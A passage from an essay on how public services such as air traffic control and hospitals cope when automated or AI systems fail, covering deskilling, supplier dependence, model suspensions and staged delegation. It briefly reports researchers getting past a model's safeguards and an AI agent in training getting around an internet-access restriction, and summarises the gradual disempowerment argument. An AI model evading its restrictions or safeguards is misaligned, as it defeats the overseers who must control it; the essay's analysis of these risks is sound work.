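If every failure lasts six hours, a system that fails once in ten years and has a fallback at 8% of capacity loses an average of 0.55 hours of work a year (0.1 × 6 × 0.92). A system that fails every year but has a fallback at 90% loses 0.6 hours (1 × 6 × 0.1). The second system fails ten times as often but loses only slightly more work. The averages understate the harm from the system that rarely fails, because its losses come all at once, on a day when thousands of people are stuck. The 8% is roughly the share of normal capacity that Britain's air traffic control company could handle by hand in August 2023.

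### One flight plan

Airlines file a flight plan to tell controllers the route, speed and type of each aircraft. On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, NATS lost its ability to process these plans automatically. The software was conventional, not AI. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the failure to a single valid plan:

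1. An airline filed a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The route included Devil's Lake in North Dakota, a waypoint with the code DVL.
2. Eurocontrol converted the plan to a European format and added more waypoints, including Deauville in France, which also has the code DVL.
3. At 08:32, NATS's software looked for the points where the flight would enter and leave British airspace. It found the entry point, then rejected two possible exit points because they weren't in the airline's original plan.
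4. It tried Deauville next. The original plan did contain "DVL", so the software accepted it, and the flight now appeared to leave Britain before it arrived.
5. The software treated the plan as corrupt and shut itself down to keep bad data away from controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and shut down too.

All this took about 20 seconds. The backup had its own room, power supply and data feed, but it ran the same software as the primary system on the same type of hardware. It protected NATS against broken equipment but not against a software fault that could stop both systems.

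The software had processed more than 15 million plans without meeting this combination, and both NATS and the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, said that nobody could reasonably have found it in advance. The review panel was more critical, because NATS had specified that the software must handle duplicate waypoint names and the supplier's programmers had missed this. NATS later discovered that the original 2018 version had a different check, which would have sent this one plan to an employee and continued processing the rest. The supplier left that check out when it rewrote the software in 2021.

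Staff had to type in every flight plan. They could manage about 60 an hour, but a typical busy hour brings 700 to 800. The control centre at Swanwick had seven terminals for the job, and staff at the other centre, in Scotland, were trained only to make minor edits. Controllers could still use four hours of stored plans, but these went out of date as flights changed, so staff concentrated on entering plans for aircraft already in the air. NATS limited traffic to 360 flights an hour at 11:00, then to 60, and finally to 30 at 13:00.

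Repairs took nearly six hours, partly because another system kept resending the faulty plan whenever engineers reconnected the software. The engineer on call took an hour and a half to reach the site. NATS did not contact the supplier for more than four hours, and the supplier's engineers estimate they then found the solution within 30 minutes. NATS had experts on each of the two systems, but the supplier better understood how the two were connected.

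The failure affected over 700,000 passengers, including about 300,000 whose flights airlines cancelled, and probably cost £75 million to £100 million. According to NATS, airlines cancelled more than 1,500 flights that day. Nobody reported a safety incident resulting from the failure. The fallback therefore served its main purpose, safety, by keeping aircraft on the ground. A hospital can't do the same, because it can't limit how many people fall ill.

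The panel asked NATS about a larger manual fallback. NATS calculated that reaching 80% of the software's capacity would take about 200 more staff for the busiest seven months of the year, at £10.75 million annually. It also said that so much typing would introduce dangerous errors. The panel agreed that the larger fallback wasn't justified. Even if the extra staff had prevented the entire cost of the failure, they would have paid for themselves only if such failures happened more than once every seven to nine years.

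The panel made 34 recommendations. It wanted NATS to review its contingency arrangements, have better-qualified engineers on site at busy times, and explain which of its backups run different software. It asked the whole industry to rehearse major failures. The regulator had until then chosen which systems to audit mainly on safety, so the panel wanted it to consider how much traffic a fallback could carry as well.

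The industry held its first joint rehearsal in February 2025, according to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Recommendations from the Independent Review of NERL’s August 2023 Flight Planning System* (2025). The *Addendum* (2026) lists every recommendation as either complete or part of continuing work. The recommendation on contingency arrangements was one of the last two to close. The regulator's updates on it mention a systems review and a new traffic volume manager post but give no new figure for manual capacity, so passengers can't tell how much better NATS would cope with a repeat of the August 2023 failure.

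### London's laboratories after a cyberattack

Hospitals in south-east London needed their manual fallback for months, whereas NATS needed its own for one day. Synnovis runs blood tests and other laboratory work for the hospitals. On 3 June 2024, criminals attacked it with ransomware, software that locks a victim's computers until the victim pays. Laboratory staff could still test samples, but they had to do much of the recording and reporting by hand. A month later the laboratories were working at 54% of their earlier capacity, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Thousands of hospital appointments and procedures postponed after cyber attack* (2024).

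NHS England's *Update on cyber incident* (2024) reports that the two worst-affected hospital trusts had postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures by 22 September. About four-fifths of the postponed procedures fell in the first four weeks of the incident, but more than half of the postponed appointments came later. The hospitals evidently restored planned procedures sooner than outpatient appointments.

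Urgent and emergency care stayed open, but hospitals could no longer match blood to patients as quickly. They therefore used more type O, which doctors can give when they don't know a patient's blood type, and the health service had to appeal for donors. A paper fallback can use up supplies that other hospitals also need.

NHS England reported in August that Synnovis had to rebuild more than 60 computer systems. The blood transfusion systems were among the last to return, according to Healthcare Management's *Most services back on track after cyber attack on London hospitals*.

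Many of the postponed patients probably came to little harm, but a late test result can be fatal. King's College Hospital confirmed in 2025 that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption, and that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several contributing factors. The attack hit ordinary laboratory computers, but a hospital that lost an AI system for 16 weeks would have a similar problem, because staff can make up for a missing system with overtime for a day or two, but hardly for that long.

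### How people lose a skill

A manual fallback needs people who can still do the work. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, an international survey about lung procedures, defines deskilling as the decline of clinicians' existing skills because automation leaves them less independent practice. The mechanisms it lists include automation bias and cognitive offloading (relying on the machine to remember or reason).

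Bainbridge warned that a service can also lose skills even when no individual's skills decline, if its experts retire and their successors have only ever worked with the machine. Extra practice helps doctors whose skills have faded, but it doesn't replace the skills lost when experts retire.

Some skills aren't worth keeping. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (Yao, 2026) points out that most people no longer calculate with logarithm tables and are no worse off. Yao is more concerned about "capacity dissolution", in which an institution keeps producing good work but its people lose the ability to explain, challenge or repair it. This can happen even if a few specialists keep their skills. The argument is conceptual and offers no data, but the long search for the fault at NATS is a fair example of how hard repairs can be.

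### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

In the best-known study of deskilling, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined whether doctors in Poland who had started using AI software during colonoscopies became worse at finding adenomas without it. Adenomas are growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and the software marks suspicious spots on the video for the doctor.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study of 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI. The study covered four centres, in the three months before AI software arrived and the three months after. Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards they found one in 22.4% (145 of 648). The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

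Other explanations are harder to rule out. The researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI or not, and they compared two short periods in different seasons. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, although the result held up after the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups. The centres also carried out 734 colonoscopies with AI in the later period, so their total rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The study gives good reason to worry about deskilling, but it doesn't establish that AI caused the decline.

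A Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a slightly different measure from the Polish one.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
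|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment, neither group's results differed significantly between the period before AI and the period after its removal. Six of the 13 doctors did worse than at the start, five did better and two stayed about the same, which is roughly what chance would produce.

The trial is reassuring but doesn't refute the Polish study. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval allows a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The software hadn't helped these doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it. The inexperienced doctors were learning throughout the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

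The two studies also tested different situations. The Polish doctors were still using AI with other patients when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade once doctors stop using AI. That would help a hospital that gives up its software permanently, but a hospital whose software suddenly fails has doctors who were using it until recently, which is much closer to the Polish situation.

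### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Airline pilots have faced this problem for decades, because autopilots do most of the flying. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, though they said they seldom practised them. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

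*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) tested 126 airline pilots on a simulated approach and found that those with less recent practice flew it less precisely by hand. Long-haul pilots get little practice because each long flight includes only one landing. The study compared existing groups of pilots, so differences other than practice may explain part of the gap.

In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The crew pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, didn't recognise what was happening, and crashed, killing all 228 people aboard. Confusing warnings contributed, so the accident can't be attributed to lost skill alone. But it fits Casner's finding that working out what has gone wrong may be harder than moving the controls. This is worrying for doctors and judges, whose work is mostly thinking.

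### A workforce that shrinks unnoticed

Suppose a service has 100 people who can do a job without its AI system. Each year 6% of them leave, and the service stops recruiting because the system does the work. After *n* years the number left is:

100 × 0.94ⁿ

After eight years, about 61 qualified staff remain. If the service starts recruiting then and training takes three years, about 51 will be left when the first recruits qualify. Some of those 51 will have to spend their time teaching, and possibly none will have done the job unaided for years.

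Training can't be rushed either. In one study that Pedersen and colleagues cite, trainees needed 325 colonoscopies on men and 539 on women to reach an adequate detection rate.

To stay at 100, the service would need six newly qualified people a year. If a third of trainees dropped out, it would have to recruit nine trainees a year for a job that a machine normally does. A manager under pressure to save money would find that recruitment hard to defend after several years without a failure.

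The review warns that by 2030 the people who know how to maintain NATS's flight-planning software will have retired. NATS plans to introduce the replacement that same year, but it had earlier aimed to do so in the 2000s and then by 2015. Another delay could leave it with an old system that nobody there fully understands.

### What it costs to stay ready

Cutting staff to save money with AI can weaken the fallback. If AI lets 60 people do the work of 100 and a hospital cuts the other 40 posts, the remaining staff can do at most 60% of the work when the AI stops. If the hospital instead keeps those 40 people to shorten waiting lists, it gives up the savings on wages, but it can move them back to their old work in an emergency.

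The table shows the rough cost of three ways to preserve skill at a hospital that does cut the posts, assuming 220 working days a year.

| Remedy | Posts it takes back, out of 40 saved | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staff do a tenth of all cases without AI | 4 | Patients in those cases may get worse care |
| Each of the 60 staff spends four days a year in a simulator | About 1, plus equipment and instructors | People practise only the failures that someone thought of |
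| A separate group does a fifth of all cases without AI | 8 | Everyone else still gets no practice |

Scheduled work without AI gives the most realistic practice, but it may make patients' care worse. At the detection rates in the Swedish breast screening trial, screening a tenth of women without AI would find about 14 fewer cancers for every 100,000 women screened. A clinic could avoid this by having the radiologist record her own reading before she sees the AI's, which keeps her in practice but saves no time in those cases.

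Simulators let staff practise for rare emergencies without putting patients or passengers at risk, which is why airlines use them regularly. Courts could do something similar for very little money by giving judges old case files to decide without software. Rehearsals involving a whole organisation also expose problems that individual practice can't. The review panel thought realistic testing would have shown that NATS's conference call system couldn't handle a major failure.

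Keeping a share of cases for a separate group is the most expensive remedy in the table, but it gives trainees somewhere to learn. The hospital should choose those cases at random, because if the software took all the easy ones, trainees would have to start on hard ones.

Hiring people just to wait for a failure seems the least promising option. When the panel asked about keeping specialist engineers on site at all times, NATS said this would take 102 more staff and cost at least £11.5 million a year. It also doubted that these engineers could stay expert, because its current specialists learn by working on projects. Bainbridge described operators who had the same trouble staying skilled while they watched a machine.

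### When another machine is enough

Some services don't need a fallback for a short failure because their work can wait. A clinic can postpone eye screening for a week, and a council can extend the deadline for parking appeals. A bail hearing does need a fallback, because someone is waiting for it in a police cell.

For work that can't wait, another machine is often a better fallback than people if it can take over quickly and is unlikely to fail for the same reason. After a fault on 30 July 2025, NATS said it had fixed a radar-related problem by quickly switching to a backup system (Topham 2025, *Air traffic control failure an isolated incident, says UK minister after meeting*). International Airport Review's *Second major air traffic control technical outage in two years* reports that the fault lasted only 20 minutes but still led to more than 150 cancelled flights, about a tenth of the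 number cancelled in the 2023 outage. Flight planning also suits a machine fallback because even 200 extra typists couldn't have fully replaced the software.

A backup machine is less useful when the main system keeps running but gives wrong answers. NATS's software stopped when it reached an impossible result, so everyone knew it had failed. An AI model given the same flight plan might have produced a plausible but wrong route, and the backup would have stayed idle until somebody noticed the error. In a hospital, a pharmacist might notice that a dose looks too high, but she is less likely to if she hasn't worked out a dose herself for years.

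## Dependence on suppliers

A hospital usually gets its backup system from a company, as it does its main system, and the company can stop supplying it. The more time and money the hospital would need to do without that company, the more it depends on it.

A hospital can rely on a contractor every day but hardly depend on it if the contractor is easy to replace. If the laundry that washes a hospital's sheets closed, the hospital would run short within days, but another laundry could take over the next week at a similar price.

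Suppose a supplier gives *N* days' notice before withdrawing a system, and the hospital needs *T* days to choose, test and install another. If the fallback again provides a share *f* of normal capacity, and *T* is longer than *N*, then:

work lost = (*T* − *N*) × (1 − *f*)

If the hospital gets 60 days' notice that its system will be withdrawn and a replacement takes 150 days, it must rely on its fallback for 90 days. With a fallback that handles 60% of the normal work, it loses the equivalent of 36 days' work. In a sudden 18-day outage it would lose only about seven, because it can return to the old system instead of waiting for a replacement.

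Dependence can also raise the price a hospital pays, even if it never switches supplier. If switching would cost £3 million and the next contract lasts five years, the current supplier can charge up to £600,000 a year more than an equally good rival before switching would save the hospital money.

### Where dependence comes from

Data formats are the most familiar source of dependence, as American hospitals found with electronic records. An AI supplier might give a hospital its patient records on request but store years of alert settings and staff corrections in a format that no other product can read.

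Staff's experience with a system also makes it harder to change suppliers. Nurses who have used a warning system for three years know which of its alarms usually mean nothing, and that knowledge is useless or even dangerous with a different system. Redesigned work is even harder to reverse. After NATS replaced controllers' paper strips with iFACTS, going back would have meant changing how controllers worked as well as supplying the paper. Deskilling makes *T* longer still.

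AI creates a kind of dependence on suppliers that most older software didn't. A hospital that buys an ordinary program can often keep running its copy after the maker goes bankrupt. But the most capable language models run on computers controlled by the models' owners, so the hospital sends text out and gets an answer back without having a copy of the model. If the owner changes the model, the hospital can't inspect it to find out what changed.

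Many public bodies can depend on the same supplier at once. The Petrie-Flom Center's *The Use of AI by Government Healthcare Agencies* describes a complaint that defective software from Deloitte, a consulting firm, wrongly ended many Texans' Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Twenty other states used the software. Regulators haven't acted on the complaint, and the software followed fixed rules. Still, a state that wanted to replace it might have found other states looking for a new supplier at the same time.

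Spending figures are a better measure of reliance on suppliers than of dependence on them. In *AI and the Public Sector*, a paper for the British campaign group Open Rights Group, Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026) reports more than 1,500 AI contracts in the British public sector, with a reported value of £3.35 billion. Some of those may be easy to replace. A long contract, such as the FAA's 12-year one for traffic-planning software, makes the supplier less likely to leave, but it also gives the agency fewer occasions to find out whether it could manage without that supplier.

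### When access changed

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic, an American AI company, suspended its new model Claude Fable 5 for all users. The US government had imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it, whether in the United States or abroad. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so Americans lost access too. The government lifted the controls 18 days later, and the model returned on 1 July.

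The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past some of the model's safeguards and used it to identify weaknesses in software. Anthropic, which was a party to the dispute, says that weaker models that stayed available could find the same weaknesses. Even if a hospital had judged the dispute correctly, that would not have protected it from losing access to the model.

The suspension affected all of the model's users, but it isn't known to have interrupted a critical public service. Fable 5 was three days old, so hardly anyone could have built a service around it. The same order against a model that hospitals had used for two years would be much more serious, especially for hospitals outside the United States, whose governments had no say. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the settlement as a fragile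 truce.

Anthropic planned to remove the model from ordinary subscriptions a week after its return and charge for each use. Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) reports that the company postponed the change until 12 July after complaints, and that an employee said the model would rejoin the standard plans when "capacity allows". The change affected subscribers, and a private company may set its own prices, but a public body can rarely change its budget in a week.

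Companies also retire old models, because running them takes up computers that could run newer ones. Anthropic's policy has been to give at least 60 days' notice. Every customer, including public institutions, then has to switch to another model. No retirement is known to have stopped a hospital, court or control centre from working, but retirement can make good evidence out of date. The Nairobi trial tested a tool built on GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT in February 2026 but left available to developers. Once a clinic switches to another model, the trial's results no longer describe the tool it uses.

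A dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department tested how quickly public bodies can leave an AI supplier. Anthropic wanted assurances that the department wouldn't use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and the department refused. In late February 2026, President Trump told most agencies to stop using Anthropic's products immediately. According to PBS, he gave the Defense Department six months to do so because the technology was embedded in military platforms. The law firm Goodwin (2026) notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted Anthropic to keep providing its services during that time, even as he declared the company a risk to national security.

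Other departments moved much faster. The Department of Health and Human Services cut off its employees' access to Claude on the following Monday, and Satter and Rozen report that it pointed them to ChatGPT and Gemini. The State Department switched its in-house chatbot to an OpenAI model, according to Republic World's *After Pentagon, More Agencies Switch to OpenAI*. FedScoop describes agencies mostly using Claude for tasks such as reports, coding and summarising documents. A person can switch to another chatbot for those tasks the same afternoon.

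Even so, NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude* quotes a Food and Drug Administration employee as saying that the decision would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts". This is one employee's estimate, but it is plausible that logging in to a rival took a minute and rebuilding what staff had made with Claude took far longer. The reports describe public bodies losing an office tool and don't describe any patients losing treatment.

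On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that a supply chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that it would add more. They did not find that Anthropic had sabotaged anything. A California court had earlier held that the Pentagon illegally punished the company for its criticism.

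Whoever was right about the weapons, the judges recognized that a supplier's restrictions can stop any customer, including a public service, from doing lawful work. Fable 5's safeguards, for instance, block requests to find software vulnerabilities even when the purpose might be defensive. A hospital recovering from a ransomware attack could have good reason to make such a request.

### Pauses for safety

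In September 2026, OpenAI said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to an agent in training that had got around a restriction on internet access.

News reports mostly treated this as a pause in training, and it isn't known to have cut off a public service. If a company applied such a pause to its customers, an agent that arranges hospital discharges would stop arranging them, though it might still be able to describe how.

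A hospital shouldn't want a contract that forbids its supplier from switching off a model. If the supplier discovers that its agents ignore limits on what they may do, the hospital needs it to stop them quickly, and penalties for interrupting the service would give the supplier a reason to wait. So a hospital that uses a risky model has to accept that the supplier may switch it off at a bad moment, and has to rely on its fallback for protection.

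### Updates that change the decision

When a supplier updates a model, the public body using it can get a different answer to an identical case from one day to the next, even though the product's name, price and place on the screen may not have changed.

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked two versions of GPT-4, released three months apart, whether various numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the later version was less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. These models are old, so the scores don't reflect what current models can do, but a customer who saw only the name "GPT-4" would have had no warning of the drop.

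An update can also change many decisions even if it improves accuracy. Suppose a court's software decides 10,000 yes-or-no claims, and the old version gets 5% wrong and the new one 3%. If the new version's errors are all among the old one's, 200 decisions change, all for the better. If the two versions make entirely different errors, 800 decisions change, and 300 of those go from right to wrong. The supplier would announce the same improvement in both cases.

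Human judges also disagree with each other and retire, but a country replaces them gradually, and a higher court publishes its reasons when it changes the law. After a software update, what supervising staff had learned about the system's typical mistakes may no longer be true.

Many suppliers now let customers stay on a dated version, which solves most of this problem until the version is retired, but suppliers can still change the software around the model. When Fable 5 returned, it had a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and blocked requests went to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic says it tells users when a request is passed on, and accepts that the classifier flags more harmless coding requests than before. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that one testing group's debugging score for the restored product fell from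 86.2 to 25.9. Nobody has independently verified that result, and it may mostly reflect requests that went to Opus 4.8, but customers whose requests were passed on still got answers from a different model.

### Ways to depend less

The remedies on offer protect against different losses.

| Remedy | If the supplier retires the model | If a government bans it | If an update changes decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
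| Open-weight model on the service's own computers | The copy keeps working | The copy works, but using it may be illegal | The service chooses when to update |
| Publicly owned system | The owner decides | Depends on whose government it is | Depends on who controls updates |
| Second supplier | Works if staff have already tested it | Works unless the ban covers both | Reveals some changes, prevents none |
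| Escrow | Works only if the contract covers retirement | Probably fails | No help |
| Exit test | Shows how long a move takes | Shows how long a move takes | Shows which decisions would change |

Anyone can download an open-weight model, and its developer can't take back a copy that a hospital already has. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by only about three months on average. The gap may have changed since, and it could be larger in medicine or law than on general tests. Still, a hospital that spends six months testing a system before using it will be several months behind the newest models anyway.

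Running the model is the harder part, because the hospital needs expensive computers and people who can keep them secure. If it hires a company to do this, it depends on a supplier again. The hospital can inspect the model, but that may not explain a particular dose. The developer may also decide not to release the next version, leaving the hospital with a model that nobody is improving.

Mackenzie-Gray Scott recommends that the public sector develop its own open-source alternatives. Switzerland has partly done this with Apertus, an open language model that its public universities and national supercomputing centre released in 2025. If the public sector owns a system, no company can raise its price or withdraw it. But a government has to keep paying for new versions, and it may be a worse owner than a company for some purposes. For example, a ministry that controlled the courts' software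 could influence cases in which it was a party. Public ownership also doesn't remove political risk, since the government caused the interruptions in both the Fable 5 suspension and the Claude ban.

A second supplier would have been the most useful remedy in those two cases. The State Department could switch its chatbot because another company had a comparable model ready. But a second supplier helps only if it is independent of the first. Hospitals could buy Fable 5 from Anthropic, Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all four routes closed at the same time. Two different models may also make the same errors. A hospital has to test both models and keep staff familiar with them, which is expensive for a backup it hopes never to need.

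Under an escrow agreement, a third party holds a copy of the supplier's software and releases it to the customer if, for example, the supplier goes bankrupt. This works reasonably well for programs that run on an ordinary computer. But a leading AI model may be worth billions to its owner, who therefore has a strong reason not to give a third party a copy, and the customer would still need the computers and engineers to run it. Releasing a model while a government order forbids its use could also be a crime. Anthropic said in 2025 that it would preserve the models it has released for as long as the company exists. That might let an investigator rerun an old decision, but it doesn't give a hospital the right to keep using the model.

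An exit test is a planned attempt to leave a supplier. The hospital exports its data, loads them into another system, runs the same past cases through both systems and compares the answers, recording how long each step takes. It learns its own *T*, which most institutions can only guess, and finds out which records won't transfer. The test doesn't create a replacement system where none exists, and it makes leaving look easier than an unplanned exit would be, because staff have chosen a quiet week and the supplier is still available to help. The results also go out of date. Mackenzie-Gray Scott proposes sunset clauses, under which approval for a high-risk system expires unless renewed, and the renewal date would be a natural time to repeat the test.

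### Gradual disempowerment

So far the dependent party has been a hospital or an agency, and it could leave at some price. Kulveit et al. (2025), in *Position*, argue that whole societies could come to depend on AI systems in a way that they can't reverse. They call this gradual disempowerment. Applied to the state, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. States serve people partly because they need them. Workers pay taxes, soldiers fight, and officials have to be willing to carry out a policy.
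2. AI could do much of this work, so states would need people's labour and cooperation less.
3. Governments and companies that replace people with AI would outcompete those that don't, so few would hold back.
4. The other ways in which people influence a state, such as voting and public debate, would weaken as well, because AI would produce more of the culture and advice that shape them. Losses in the economy, culture and politics would make each other worse.
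5. Institutions could therefore drift away from human interests, perhaps permanently, without any AI system trying to seize power.

Kulveit et al. consider this a threat to humanity's existence, and they think making each AI system do what its designers intend wouldn't be enough to prevent it. For example, a benefits agency's software could follow every instruction perfectly while the instructions reflect claimants' interests less and less.

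The first premise is true in part, and the argument depends on how far it holds. States spend heavily on pensioners and on disabled people who will never work. But those people can vote and have relatives who work, so their treatment today doesn't show what would happen if hardly anyone's labour mattered. Countries that depend on oil revenue are a closer comparison, since their governments need less from taxpayers. Many of these governments are unresponsive to their citizens. Norway's is responsive, and the country was a stable democracy before it found oil, which suggests that good institutions can survive if they exist before the revenue arrives.

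In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, some rough notes on the argument, the researcher Tom Davidson expects power to collect in a few hands rather than be lost by everyone. If AI replaces workers, he argues, income goes to the AI's owners, who are human. The people who lead states and AI companies would also have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were losing control. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than such a concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

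A defender can reply that someone can hold formal power without real power. Britain collects its taxes in the king's name, but he has no say in how the government spends them. However, kings mostly lost that say through wars and revolutions, which everybody noticed. Davidson's objection seems strong against the claim that *all* humans would lose influence. It is much less comforting to a patient or a litigant, who would be powerless whether or not other people kept their influence.

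Davidson also objects that handing decisions to AI could be good for people if the AI is wiser than the officials it replaces, and that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. The second point holds only if leaving remains possible. If *T* grows every year as staff retire and work changes, a society could become less able to respond even as it understands the problem better.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the argument for including only feedback loops that make things worse. He says societies in fact push back, form movements and fight. In the Netherlands, for example, campaigners sued over SyRI, a system that linked government databases to pick out people for welfare fraud investigations, and a court stopped it in 2020. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) treats that campaign as a model for restoring legitimacy, but warns that officials often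 have an incentive to defend an existing system even as evidence of harm builds up. Resistance also needs courts that can still rule against government agencies, which is a reason to delegate courts to AI more slowly than the agencies they judge.

### What public services could show

Direct evidence is scarce. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed a large number of real conversations with AI assistants and found people treating the assistant as an authority and apparently using its scripts word for word in personal decisions. Signs of this in users' feedback increased over time, for reasons that are uncertain. Because the study is about individuals, it is evidence about how people might give up judgement, but not about whether a state would stop serving its people.

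Robodebt, Australia's unlawful debt scheme, comes closer. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) argues that automation let ministers continue with a disastrous policy long after an office of clerks would have collapsed under the complaints. This illustrates the first two premises on a small scale, since the government no longer needed staff to investigate each debt before demanding the money. The comparison with clerks is a guess, however, and the Post Office did find the many investigators and lawyers it needed to prosecute sub-postmasters.

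Researchers could test the argument by comparing agencies that automated early with similar ones that automated late. They could measure how long each agency takes to correct an error once people start complaining, and how often complaints change the policy as well as the individual case. If the argument is right, corrections should slow as an agency needs fewer staff, even if its budget holds steady. Corrections should not slow if votes and courts are enough to keep a state attentive. Governments may choose to automate services they already neglect, so the researchers would need records from before automation.

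The American departments that dropped Claude within days showed that a government can still abandon an AI system quickly when it wants to. But they acted on the president's order, not in response to complaints from the people they serve. This fits Davidson's prediction of concentrated power better than it fits a state that nobody controls or one that answers to its citizens.

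## Conditions for handing over a critical function

The American departments could drop Claude quickly because their staff still knew how to write a report without it. An institution that wants to be able to drop an AI system from a critical function can delegate the function in stages. The steps below move a function up one degree of delegation, for example from an AI that drafts decisions to one that acts unless a person stops it. They are based on practice in aviation and medicine, but no court or control room appears to have applied all of them to an AI system.

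1. Define the function and its limits, including the cases that stay with people.
2. Build a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.
3. Run a shadow trial on live cases.
4. Grant narrow authority, with rules for when to stop.
5. Widen that authority or withdraw it, depending on the results.

Suppose a group of clinics has software that drafts renewals of amlodipine, a common blood pressure drug, for doctors to sign. The clinics want the software to send each renewal to the pharmacy unless a pharmacist cancels it within four hours. They might limit the function to adults who have taken the same dose for a year and had a recent blood pressure reading. Anyone who is pregnant or has just started another drug would still see a doctor. Ordinary software can enforce these limits because each one depends on a fact in the record,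 so the AI doesn't have to judge which patients are too complicated. A function defined this narrowly saves much less time than a scheme as broad as Utah's.

During the shadow trial, doctors at the clinics handle every request without seeing the software's answer. Outside doctors then judge the cases where the software and the clinic's doctors disagreed, without knowing which answer came from the software. They should also judge some of the cases where the answers agreed, because both could be wrong. No practical trial is large enough to rule out very rare failures, so the clinics also need other evidence.

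Stop rules set out which results will suspend the system and who can suspend it. The clinics might suspend it after one serious injury, or after any week in which pharmacists cancel more than 3% of renewals. A sudden fall in cancellations should also prompt a check, because the pharmacists may have stopped reading the renewals. The clinics should set these limits before they start, since a manager who has already announced a saving will be tempted to explain away a bad week. The pharmacist on duty should be able to stop the system without first asking the supplier.

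If the results are good, the clinics can add patients, add sites or reduce the checking, preferably one at a time so that they can tell which change caused any rise in errors. They should finish each evaluation before expanding, which the FAA didn't do with SMART. Withdrawal means going back to drafts that doctors sign, which works only if the clinics still have enough doctors and have tested how long the switch takes.

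### A safety case for repeat prescriptions

The clinics' safety case might claim that fewer than one in 5,000 renewals issued by the software will seriously harm a patient. The table sets out an argument for this claim, using invented evidence.

| Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Ordinary software keeps out patients who are outside the limits | It blocked all 500 excluded records that engineers tried |
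| The AI rarely renews a prescription that it shouldn't | The shadow trial found no harmful renewals among 6,000 |
| Pharmacists catch some of the harmful renewals that remain | They caught 14 of 20 planted errors |
| Patients stay safe if the system stops | They order two weeks before their tablets run out, and staff cleared a backlog in three days in a rehearsal |

The shadow trial shows with 95% confidence that the AI makes a harmful renewal less than once in 2,000. If pharmacists miss 30% of these, harmful renewals reach patients less than about once in 6,700, which meets the claim. But the 30% figure comes from only 20 planted errors, so the true miss rate could be as high as 54%. The limit would then be about one in 3,700, and the evidence would no longer support the claim.

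The multiplication also assumes that the pharmacist and the AI fail independently. If a hospital prescribed a new drug last week and the clinic's record doesn't show it, both will probably miss any interaction with it. The argument can also leave out a danger. Amlodipine can make people's ankles swell, and a patient who would have told a doctor about this at a renewal visit may never report it on a form.

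Even good evidence can stop applying. The pharmacists may have caught those 14 errors in a quiet week and now have twice as many renewals to check. The supplier may have updated the model since the trial.

The people who write a safety case usually want the system to go ahead, and this may be the hardest problem to fix. In 2006 a fuel fire destroyed a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft that had flown for so long must be safe. The clinics could pay someone outside the project to look for flaws in the argument, and publish the findings.

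### EASA's levels for aviation

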